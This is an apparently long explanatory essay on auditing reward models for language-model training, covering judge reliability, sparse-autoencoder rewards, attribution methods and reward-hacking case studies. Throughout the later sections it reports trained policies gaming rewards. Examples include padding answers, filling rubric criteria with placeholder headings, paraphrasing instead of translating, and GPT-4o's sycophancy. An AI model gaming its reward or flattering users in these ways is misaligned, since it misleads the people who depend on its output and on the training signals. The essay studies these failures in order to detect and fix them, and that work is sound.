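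A common training method standardizes each reward within a group of answers to one prompt, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a maths problem are correct, but one has a length reward 0.01 lower than the rest because it is longer. The primary reward is the same for all eight, so it contributes nothing. Standardizing magnifies the difference in length reward, and the longer answer gets −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct and four are wrong, and each wrong answer gets −1.87. A slightly long answer is therefore penalized more than a wrong one, although both rewards have the same declared weight and the gate works as written.

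Leng and colleagues correct this by adjusting the auxiliary scores as little as possible until they never contradict the order set by the primary reward. By default, answers with a perfect primary reward also get equal auxiliary scores. The researchers proved that if the primary reward gates all the others and the weights are positive, the combined score ranks any two answers in a group in the same order as the primary reward, unless they tie on the primary reward. This result holds for every prompt, and an auditor can check the proof and the code without sampling. The method also raised each of three models' average result on 15 benchmarks by more than four points.

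The guarantee doesn't cover rewards outside the gate, which can still reverse the order, as one judged criterion for instruction following can. It also depends on the quality of the primary reward. For maths, a program can compare the answer with the correct one, but for writing, a language model judge decides which rubric criteria the answer meets. Any difference in the judge's verdict, however small, then outranks all the gated rewards. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that this strict order may be wrong for some purposes and that the auxiliary rewards end up following the judge.

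### How often judges agree with people

When people write down the criteria and weights, most of the remaining uncertainty is in the judge's verdict on each criterion. In the chest pain example, one mistaken verdict on the essential item would change the reward by 1.0/2.9, or 0.34. Studies comparing such verdicts with people's have found very different results. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks the judge from its own training runs, while *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests three inexpensive language models on public datasets.

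| Source | Criteria | People's verdicts from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Propositions about refusals and safety | The researchers | 93.6% |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | 664 rubric items for reasoning | Two of the paper's authors | 89.3% |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Teaching assistants | 76.1 to 79.2% |
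| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Medical conversations (HealthBench) | Physicians | 70.4 to 79.6% |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Ratings of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | Paid annotators | 39.2 to 54.6% |

The two highest figures come from teams that checked their own judges against their own labels. Mu and colleagues also adjusted the grader's instructions by hand until they worked well on the same labeled examples. Although their criteria were unusually concrete, accuracy ranged from 99.6 percent for threatening language to 82.9 percent for whether an answer was complete and accurate. Accuracy also depended heavily on the grader's size. The smallest of the four they tried averaged 43.8 percent, worse than a coin toss.

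The HelpSteer2 result is the most relevant to reward models with named components, because ArmoRM has heads for the same five attributes. A predictor that gave every answer the same ratings would have matched the human ratings 60 percent of the time, more often than any of the three judges. The judges had to match the exact level on a five-level scale, which is harder than matching a yes or no. They also read the researchers' versions of the criteria, while the annotators had followed the dataset's original instructions. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about the boundaries between levels, such as "good" and "very good".

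Percentages can also overstate a judge's accuracy when most verdicts are the same, since a judge that nearly always gives the more common verdict will usually be right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses macro F1, which counts the "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. On HealthBench, the majority verdict of five judges scored between 0.62 and 0.69 against the physicians' majority, where 1 is perfect, depending on how the researchers presented the criteria.

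Han and Kim mainly tested whether clearer wording helps. They had a language model rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On a dataset of news summaries, the judges then agreed noticeably more with each other, but their agreement with human experts did not increase. On HealthBench, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. An auditor who saw only that the judges agreed more with each other might have concluded that the rubric had improved.

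Adding a second judge is also a weak safeguard if both make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and no text. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. An auditor therefore needs a sample of human verdicts on each criterion. The auditor could also use that sample to measure the judge's gain on the criterion, and so how much the criterion's written weight really counts.

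## Does explaining the reward by internal model features help?

A high safety score doesn't show whether it came from a refusal, a warning about medication or just a cautious tone. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this objection to models such as ArmoRM in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. ArmoRM divides the reward among 19 named heads, but people still can't see what inside the network produced each head's score, and the ratings needed to train the heads are expensive. Zhang, Shi and colleagues instead drop the named heads and divide the reward among tens of thousands of features inside the language model.

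An earlier blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), shows why this is attractive. It searched a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference pairs for the internal features whose removal changed the score most. Some of these features responded to web addresses, to "I don't know" and to "thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised another answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

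A penalty on "I don't know" matters for honesty. A reader of the post found a possible cause in the data, where the phrase appeared only in the rejected answer in 230 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 165. Removing the features usually closed only part of the gap between two scores. Another reader asked whether people could have found the same quirks just by reading high-scoring answers, which the post did not test.

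### Tens of thousands of features in place of 19 heads

A single number in an internal state usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so labeling the numbers one by one doesn't work. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the state as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns the state x into a much longer list z and keeps only the k largest entries. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

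$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version. Researchers hope that limiting each text to a few features will lead each feature to represent one recognizable thing.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues published the final version of their paper on SARM, their reward model, in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in March 2026. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on internal states from halfway through Llama-3's network, using 50 million passages of web text. They used only the state at the end of each sentence because they wanted features that describe a whole passage rather than single words. In the larger version, each state has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

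They then discarded the decoder and the upper half of the language model, froze the encoder, and attached a reward head directly to the features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i \, z_i$$

The head and the layers below the encoder were trained on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The head's weights are the same for every prompt, unlike ArmoRM's, and the active features account for the whole score.

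To name the features, the team ran the finished model on answers from another dataset, RM-Bench, collected the passages on which each feature was active, and asked GPT-4o to describe what those passages had in common. For example, feature 60427 has the label "Ethical considerations" and a weight of +0.000706, so an activation of 10 on an answer would add about 0.007 to the reward.

The paper includes three passages for this feature. One warns against asking for sensitive information by email, and one suggests discussing equality and respect. The third is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." GPT-4o identified no clear deviation from a theme of communication, privacy and ethics, but the third passage is a stock closing line. If the feature responds to such lines, a polite ending could raise an answer's "ethics" score. An auditor could test this by adding the line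 to answers on other subjects. Similarly, the feature labeled "Derogatory and offensive" was active on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

The obvious way to test the labels is to use them to predict where their features will be active on new text, but the paper reports no such experiment. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training guarantees that the features match human concepts.

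### Steering and accuracy

To show that people can control the model through its features, the team chose the feature most closely associated with preferred answers to RM-Bench's safety prompts. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts clearly rose, while scores for all other answers stayed about the same.

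Part of this result follows from the formula, because changing a feature's weight can't affect the reward for an answer on which the feature is inactive. The experiment also showed that the feature was active on many good answers to safety prompts and had little effect on the comparison group. But that group combined rejected answers to safety prompts with answers on every other subject, so a rise in reward for the rejected safety answers would be hard to see. The paper also doesn't report whether the change made the model choose the better answer more often.

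*SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to existing reward models without retraining them. It uses pairs of answers written in different formats to find the features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features during scoring.

SARM performed well on RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 4.3 billion | 71.5 |
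| SARM, random layer instead of the trained encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |

SARM slightly outperformed Skywork-Reward v0.2, an ordinary reward model from the team that released the 80,000 pairs, even though SARM has little more than half as many parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 still scores far higher, at 84.1, but SARM is good evidence that a reward made of sparse features can be accurate.

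However, high accuracy doesn't support the labels, because the version with a random layer had no pretrained features to interpret and still beat ArmoRM. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related doubt about the autoencoders. It compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network kept its random starting values. The partly random versions were only 3 to 8 percent worse at predicting known concepts from five features at a time.

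Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many features people should have to read. In a smaller SARM, cutting the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the benchmark score by only half a point. The team kept 144 as a compromise between readable features and accurate reconstruction of the internal state.

### What training does to a feature's meaning

Freezing the encoder fixes which direction in the internal state activates a feature, but the texts that push the state in that direction could still change, because the layers below the encoder produce the state and kept learning from preference pairs. Training could make feature 60427 more active on popular answers if that improved the predictions, even when those answers had nothing to do with ethics. A general preference signal could spread across many features this way, as leakage can spread it across named heads.

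In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured this kind of drift in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logic, maths and safety data, with 2,000 examples for each, then used a frozen autoencoder, trained only on the original model, to analyze the same test texts before and after fine-tuning. The table shows cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

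| Position in the network | Raw internal states | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway up | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Near the top | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.56 to 0.71 |

So a barely changed state can noticeably change which features are active. SARM's encoder sits halfway up the model, where the drift was smaller. SARM also trained with a lower learning rate, but on far more examples, and it trained through the encoder, which put direct pressure on the lower layers to change the features. We therefore can't infer the size of SARM's drift from Chopra's figures.

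A feature can also become active on different texts for good reasons. For example, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should represent those requests differently. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a larger model on maths mainly shifted a small subset of features, which were tied to particular abilities, so most of SARM's features may have kept their meaning. But the features that changed could be the ones that matter most to the reward, since the training adjusted the reward.

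Writing the labels after training was sensible, because they describe the finished model. But the autoencoder learned to rebuild the original model's states, and the paper doesn't report how well it could rebuild the finished model's. An auditor with the original Llama-3 could run the same texts through both models and compare which passages activate each feature. It would also help to paraphrase the passages, because *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) points out that the SARM paper does not address rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged.

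### Contribution and causal effect

SARM calculates the score directly from the features, so removing an active feature changes the reward by exactly its contribution. This isn't true of parts deeper inside a network. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared the contributions of such parts with the changes in reward when they were removed, using Skywork-Reward v0.2 and ArmoRM.

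Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has two parts. An attention part moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The final internal state is the sum of the outputs of all 64 parts plus the initial representation of the last token. Leaving aside a normalization step, the score is a weighted sum of that state, so it splits exactly into one contribution for each part p:

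$$\text{contribution}_p = w \cdot o_p$$

Here o is the part's output at the last token and w is the reward head's list of weights. To measure the causal effect, Nadaf replaced a part's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and ran the rest of the network again:

$$\text{effect}_p = R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{preferred, with } p \text{ swapped})$$

Suppose an early part detects a refusal and contributes 0 points to the score directly, but a later part uses its output to subtract 3 points. Replacing the early part's output with its output on an answer without a refusal would then change the score by 3. Conversely, if a part contributes 2 points but a later part would make up for their loss, replacing the first part's output has no effect on the score.

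Nadaf ranked the 64 parts by the size of their contribution and by the size of their effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Preference pair | Skywork-Reward v0.2 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
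| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A part's contribution to the score did not predict how much the score changed when Nadaf swapped that part. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, although its contribution was unremarkable.

Nadaf attributes the weak effects of late parts to redundancy, with other parts compensating. That can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP, because no part comes after it. The way the library aligns the two answers may matter more. The library swaps outputs token by token, up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps the original output of the last MLP. The head reads only that token, so the swap can't affect the score. Swapping an early part still affects the score, because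 later attention parts carry the changes to the last token. Repeating the test on answers of equal length would show how much of the disagreement comes from this alignment.

The sample is also tiny. Nadaf used one preference pair for each quality, so each mean is calculated from three pairs. For ArmoRM, the library replaces the gating network and the length correction with a plain average of the 19 heads' weights, so the ArmoRM figures describe a score that the model itself does not output.

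The experiment is a good reason not to treat a list of large contributions as a list of causes, though it doesn't establish that contributions are usually misleading. Such a list also may not be very informative. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category tested on both models, so its presence explains little about why one particular answer won. Nadaf's library can also split a reward into autoencoder features, but the paper leaves that experiment for later.

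### Reconstructing a reward from a policy's answers

Outsiders often can't get the reward model at all. *IR³* tries to reconstruct one from the answers of a policy before and after reinforcement learning. If training made an answer much more likely, the reward presumably favored it:

$$R = \log \frac{\text{probability after training}}{\text{probability before training}} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

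If one answer became ten times as likely and another's probability didn't change, their reconstructed rewards would differ by log 10, or about 2.3. The method trains a new network to pick the trained policy's answer out of a set that also contains four answers by the original policy, rather than calculating these probabilities directly. It uses the network's scores as the reconstructed reward. The constant for each prompt remains unknown, which is harmless because only differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

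The researchers tested this on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the real and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89 for UltraRM. The two rewards ranked the same answer higher in 83.8 percent of pairs for ArmoRM and up to 87.8 percent for the others.

A sparse autoencoder then turns the reconstructed reward into a scorecard:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$$

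Each f is a feature's activation, and ω is the fixed number of points it adds per unit of activation. To find features involved in reward hacking, the researchers flag any whose contribution on known hacked answers is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For a policy that had learned to write overlong answers, this flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

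The flagged features distinguished hacked answers from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as measuring length. The researchers also retrained an overcautious policy with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful prompts rose from 89.8 to 91.2 percent.

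This is useful for diagnosing a policy, but the scorecard is two approximations away from the original reward model. The reconstruction disagrees with ArmoRM on about one pair in six, and the autoencoder loses some of the reconstructed score. The reconstruction would probably miss any quirk of the reward model that the policy never learned to exploit, because that quirk wouldn't affect the policy's answers. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is supposed to find, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated, as the paper acknowledges.

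### Testing explanations by rewriting answers

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains rewards using the text of the answers instead of the reward model's internal features. It trains a language model to read two answers and describe what made one score higher, for example "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." The paper calls each description a mechanism.

The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposes mechanisms for 4,000 new answer pairs. To test each mechanism, another language model adds the described behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A mechanism passes if the addition raises the reward model's score and the removal lowers it. Further training makes the explainer favor the kinds of mechanisms that passed.

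He and colleagues tested RewardExplainer on three reward models that each give a single score, using 300 new pairs, and compared it with GPT-4o and an older method that selects from a fixed list of attributes. They also gave a judge each mechanism and asked which answer it favored. The ranges below cover the three reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three versions of the explainer.

| Source of the explanation | Passed both rewriting tests | Pointed to the higher-scoring answer |
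|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19 to 23% | 72 to 74% |
| GPT-4o | 35 to 38% | 75 to 79% |
| RewardExplainer | 38 to 48% | 82 to 92% |

The last column shows that a plausible explanation can easily be wrong. Most of RewardExplainer's mechanisms pointed to the right answer, but more than half failed at least one rewriting test. The tests are lenient, since a change of any size in the right direction counts. If the two rewrites moved the score up or down at random, about 25 percent of mechanisms would pass both.

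Rewrites can also change more than intended. In one of the paper's examples, the mechanism is an invitation to the user to specify a type of wave. The rewrite added that invitation to a poor answer but also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.47. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.31. The mechanism passed, but the deletion may explain most of the 2.47 increase.

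He and colleagues also used the explanations to look for biases. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspicious mechanisms, including padding, polished wording and unnecessary statements of numerical confidence. They then retrained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these traits. Its score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations accounted for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

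### The claims these methods can test

Internal features help most in testing the completeness claim. Named components limit an auditor to the developer's list, while internal features and open-ended explanations can reveal influences that nobody listed, such as a bonus for "thank you". One confirmed unlisted influence refutes the claim, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence in five strong reward models. It classes some failures as resistant to linear intervention, so a weighted sum of features might not isolate them.

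Rewriting responses is a more promising way to check whether a head's name is accurate than labeling features automatically. An auditor could apply RewardExplainer's tests to a single head, for example to see whether more polished wording raises an honesty score, although He and colleagues tested only overall scores. SARM makes names harder to audit in one respect, because it replaces 19 names from dataset columns with thousands written by GPT-4o, and each would need its own test.

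SARM's fixed weights make part of the weighting claim easy to check. But to find out how much safety counts, someone would have to decide which features belong to safety. The 2024 post found several overlapping features for web addresses alone. The arithmetic claim is easy to test in SARM, as it already was in ArmoRM. *IR³*'s scorecard can't be used to test it, because it adds up to a reconstructed score.

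SARM, reward-lens and RewardExplainer examine the reward model without training a policy on it, so they do not test the outcome claim. *IR³* starts from a trained policy's behavior, but it describes what that policy learned in one training run. A different policy could exploit the same reward in another way.

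## Do checks on a reward model still hold once a policy is trained on it?

Most tests of a reward model use answers collected in advance, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores new answers from the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if these new answers differ much from the ones in the benchmark, a change known as distribution shift.

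### A perfect test result that fails in use

Suppose a helpfulness head has learned the following formula without anyone noticing:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{real helpfulness} + 0.1 \times \text{hundreds of words}$$

An auditor tests the head on four answers, and a developer then trains a policy on it. All the numbers are invented.

| | Real helpfulness | Words | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
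| Test answer 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Test answer 2 | 0.4 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Test answer 3 | 0.6 | 300 | 0.60 |
| Test answer 4 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Policy before training | 0.6 | 300 | 0.60 |
| Policy midway | 0.6 | 500 | 0.80 |
| Policy after training | 0.5 | 800 | 1.05 |

The helpfulness score matches real helpfulness on every test answer, because each extra 100 words came with an extra 0.2 of helpfulness. A head that only counted words could have passed the same test. During training, the policy learns to increase only length, since padding is easier to produce than help. Its score rises to 1.05 while its real helpfulness falls to 0.5, so anyone reading the component scores sees a large gain in "helpfulness".

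A helpfulness component can pass a check while actually scoring length, if the helpful test answers were also longer. Including long, unhelpful answers in the test would expose this fault. But the helpful answers may also have had more headings, a warmer tone or more confident wording, and the auditor has to think of each possibility in advance. Training the policy reinforces any change that raises the score, whether or not anyone thought of it.

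A correction fitted to old answers can fail in the same way. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that ArmoRM's length correction reduced length bias on outputs from UltraFeedback, which its designers had used to fit it, but that the bias returned on answers unlike those outputs.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A substitute for the true reward counts as reasonable if the two correlate on the behavior of some starting policy. Hacking occurs when optimizing that substitute leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. The padded answers in the example meet this definition at the end of training but not midway, when they were longer than at the start and no less helpful.

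Reward scores can stay correlated with true quality even when a policy learns to hack the reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation in four simulated environments and found hacking even where it was significant and positive. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and it was negative in only one environment. A correlation shows whether the policy's better answers tend to score higher than its worse ones, but all of its answers could still be worse than they were before training.

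Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the starting policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty can be. But developers can't measure that correlation without an independent measure of the true reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low test error rules out a very bad policy. It also shows that an error that looks low may not be low enough, and that similar problems persist with the kind of penalty used in RLHF.

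*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that judge answers, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which performed comparably on three benchmarks of answer pairs. Each then supplied the reward for training the same smaller model under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the other policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. One pair of judges can't establish how often benchmark scores are misleading. Malik and colleagues say that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They consider it a better guide for best-of-n sampling, and advise developers to adapt the top model's training recipe to their own policy instead of simply downloading the model.

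### Training on several components

Several components might make a reward harder to game, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by training reward models on one collection of preference pairs and then using prompts from a different collection for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, trained on the second collection, supplied a "gold" score as a stand-in for true quality. These are the results with Gemma 2B, a small Google model:

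| Reward | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, with extra training on writing text | Fell | Rose |
| Separate scores for quality and length | Rose slightly | Fell |
| Single-score and multi-attribute models, trained separately and combined | Rose, but did worse than an ordinary single score | Rose steadily |
| Single-score and multi-attribute heads, trained together | Best | Best |

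Separating out length was not enough, and a weak set of attribute scores made the combined reward worse. Training on preferences and attribute ratings together worked best, but the resulting model did about equally well when its final score came from the preference head alone. The attribute ratings had improved the shared feature extractor, so the policy could benefit from them even when the attribute scores weren't part of its reward. This is a good reason to collect such ratings, but it doesn't show that displaying or adding up the components prevents hacking. The gold score also came from another reward model, which could share some of the same faults.

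A policy can also abandon one component for another. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average total reward. If two rewards are unrelated, each one's correlation with this training signal is

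$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

where σ is a reward's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first reward.

Readability varied more than accuracy in the translation runs. For a small Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6 percent of the time. In one case, the policy scored 0.99 for readability by paraphrasing the English instead of translating it into Japanese.

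The named parts helped here because the two curves showed, during training, which reward was dominating. But the accuracy component still gave the English paraphrase 0.57, compared with 0.69 for an actual Japanese translation, so someone watching that score would probably not have guessed that the model had stopped translating. Ichihara and colleagues fixed the imbalance by standardizing each reward separately, which raised the judge's preference to 68.8 percent. Standardizing can also magnify trivial differences, though, as in the CONCUR example, where a slightly long answer was penalized more than a wrong one.

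### Paying for behavior only when the answer is right

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter agent that answers questions with a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One measured how much the agent's answer overlapped with the correct answer (F1, from 0 to 1), and another measured whether the retrieved passages supported the agent's answer. The other three were penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

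By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but exact answers on held-out questions had fallen from an average of 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. The score for supported answers was about 88 percent. When training collapsed at step 1,302, Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

The cause was that the agent could earn points for good behavior while giving wrong answers. Verma's solution makes those points depend on correctness:

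$$\text{reward} = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times \text{behavior}$$

Here, behavior is the weighted sum of the other four parts, and σ is the function that turned points into probabilities in the credit model. Suppose one answer has an F1 of 0.5 and no behavior points, and another has an F1 of 0.2 but 0.4 behavior points. A plain sum gives them 0.5 and 0.6, so the less correct answer scores higher. With the gate, they get 0.5 and 0.24.

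Verma reports that the hacking stopped after this change. An ungated run did not collapse but did worse. A run rewarded only for F1 collapsed and made too many search calls, so the behavior points were worth keeping. There is less evidence on the individual parts. The run without the support score ran out of memory, Verma paused the one without the search penalty, and the one without the repetition penalty had not started. Two evaluations of the best agent also gave different averages, 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma does not resolve the conflict.

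In this case, accuracy on held-out questions revealed the problem. The component scores did not, because an agent with a high support score seemed to be working well. Once Verma knew something was wrong, the separate components helped explain it, but only after the theory about length had failed.

The gate also needs a reliable test, such as comparing a response with the known answer to a factual question. A request for advice about a grieving friend has no such answer. If the gate used ArmoRM's helpfulness score instead, a policy that learned to inflate that score would unlock all the other rewards too.

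### Policies that game rubrics

In rubric training, people can read every criterion, but the policy is rewarded whenever the judge marks a criterion as met, even if the judge is wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a separate medical benchmark. The training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. In a similar science experiment, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

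Yang and colleagues then compared the judges criterion by criterion. In nearly all the disagreements, the training judge gave credit and the stronger judge did not. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" without adding much content.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked at the criteria that a policy had just started to get credit for, and counted how many of these credits a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. The share rose during training with a weak judge but not with a strong one:

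| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A check on the weak judge before training would therefore have underestimated its later error rate. But the kinds of error barely changed, so an auditor could use a sample of early errors to predict which ones training will make more frequent. Across 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the most common error (32.9 percent) was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

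A better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Reading the criterion scores would not have revealed this, because the rubrics barely covered padding or errors. The paper treats the link between the rubrics and this behavior as a correlation, since the policy was not retrained with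 different rubrics.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a shortcut aimed at one criterion didn't always earn reward. Ignoring about half of them raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than no change.

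Some faults are also easier for a policy to find than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time by adding a bonus to a judge's score. They measured how often the favored feature accompanied successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The table shows their results for instruction following.

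| Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Three runs on medical questions followed the same pattern, possibly because training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, as could happen with length and helpfulness in the invented example. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, but they give auditors a reason to look first at features that usually accompany good answers, which an ordinary test set is least likely to expose.

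### Two incidents at OpenAI

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a sensible signal can cause trouble in a real product. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI describes as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update apparently weakened the main check on flattery, and the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

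OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations tracked it. The reward signals' names did not prompt anyone to stop the release. They later helped OpenAI identify the thumbs signal as a possible cause, although the company calls this an early assessment and mentions other changes, including ones to memory and data. Its account doesn't describe a test that removed only the thumbs signal. OpenAI did not need to find the cause to make the repair. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

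Named signals were much more useful in another case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI first noticed the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since that model's launch, but the increase did not seem especially alarming.

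The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

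The reward's name was not plainly wrong, since a fondness for goblins is arguably nerdy. More surprising and more serious, developers had applied the reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit. An auditor who correctly confirmed that the Nerdy reward had no weight on ordinary prompts would still have missed its effect on how the policy answered them.

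### Quicker diagnosis and repair

Defenders of named components can fairly reply that every reward has faults, and that names make them quicker to find and fix. The goblin case is good evidence for this. OpenAI found a signal that favored the creature words and removed it because it could compare the separate signals. A single merged score might have shown that goblins raised the reward, but not which part of the training setup was responsible.

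Written criteria have a similar advantage, since a developer can split a two-part criterion if a judge keeps giving full credit for half of it. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training, which could complement methods that act during training, such as Rubric Dropout. *IR³* makes a similar repair to internal features by penalizing those related to hacking.

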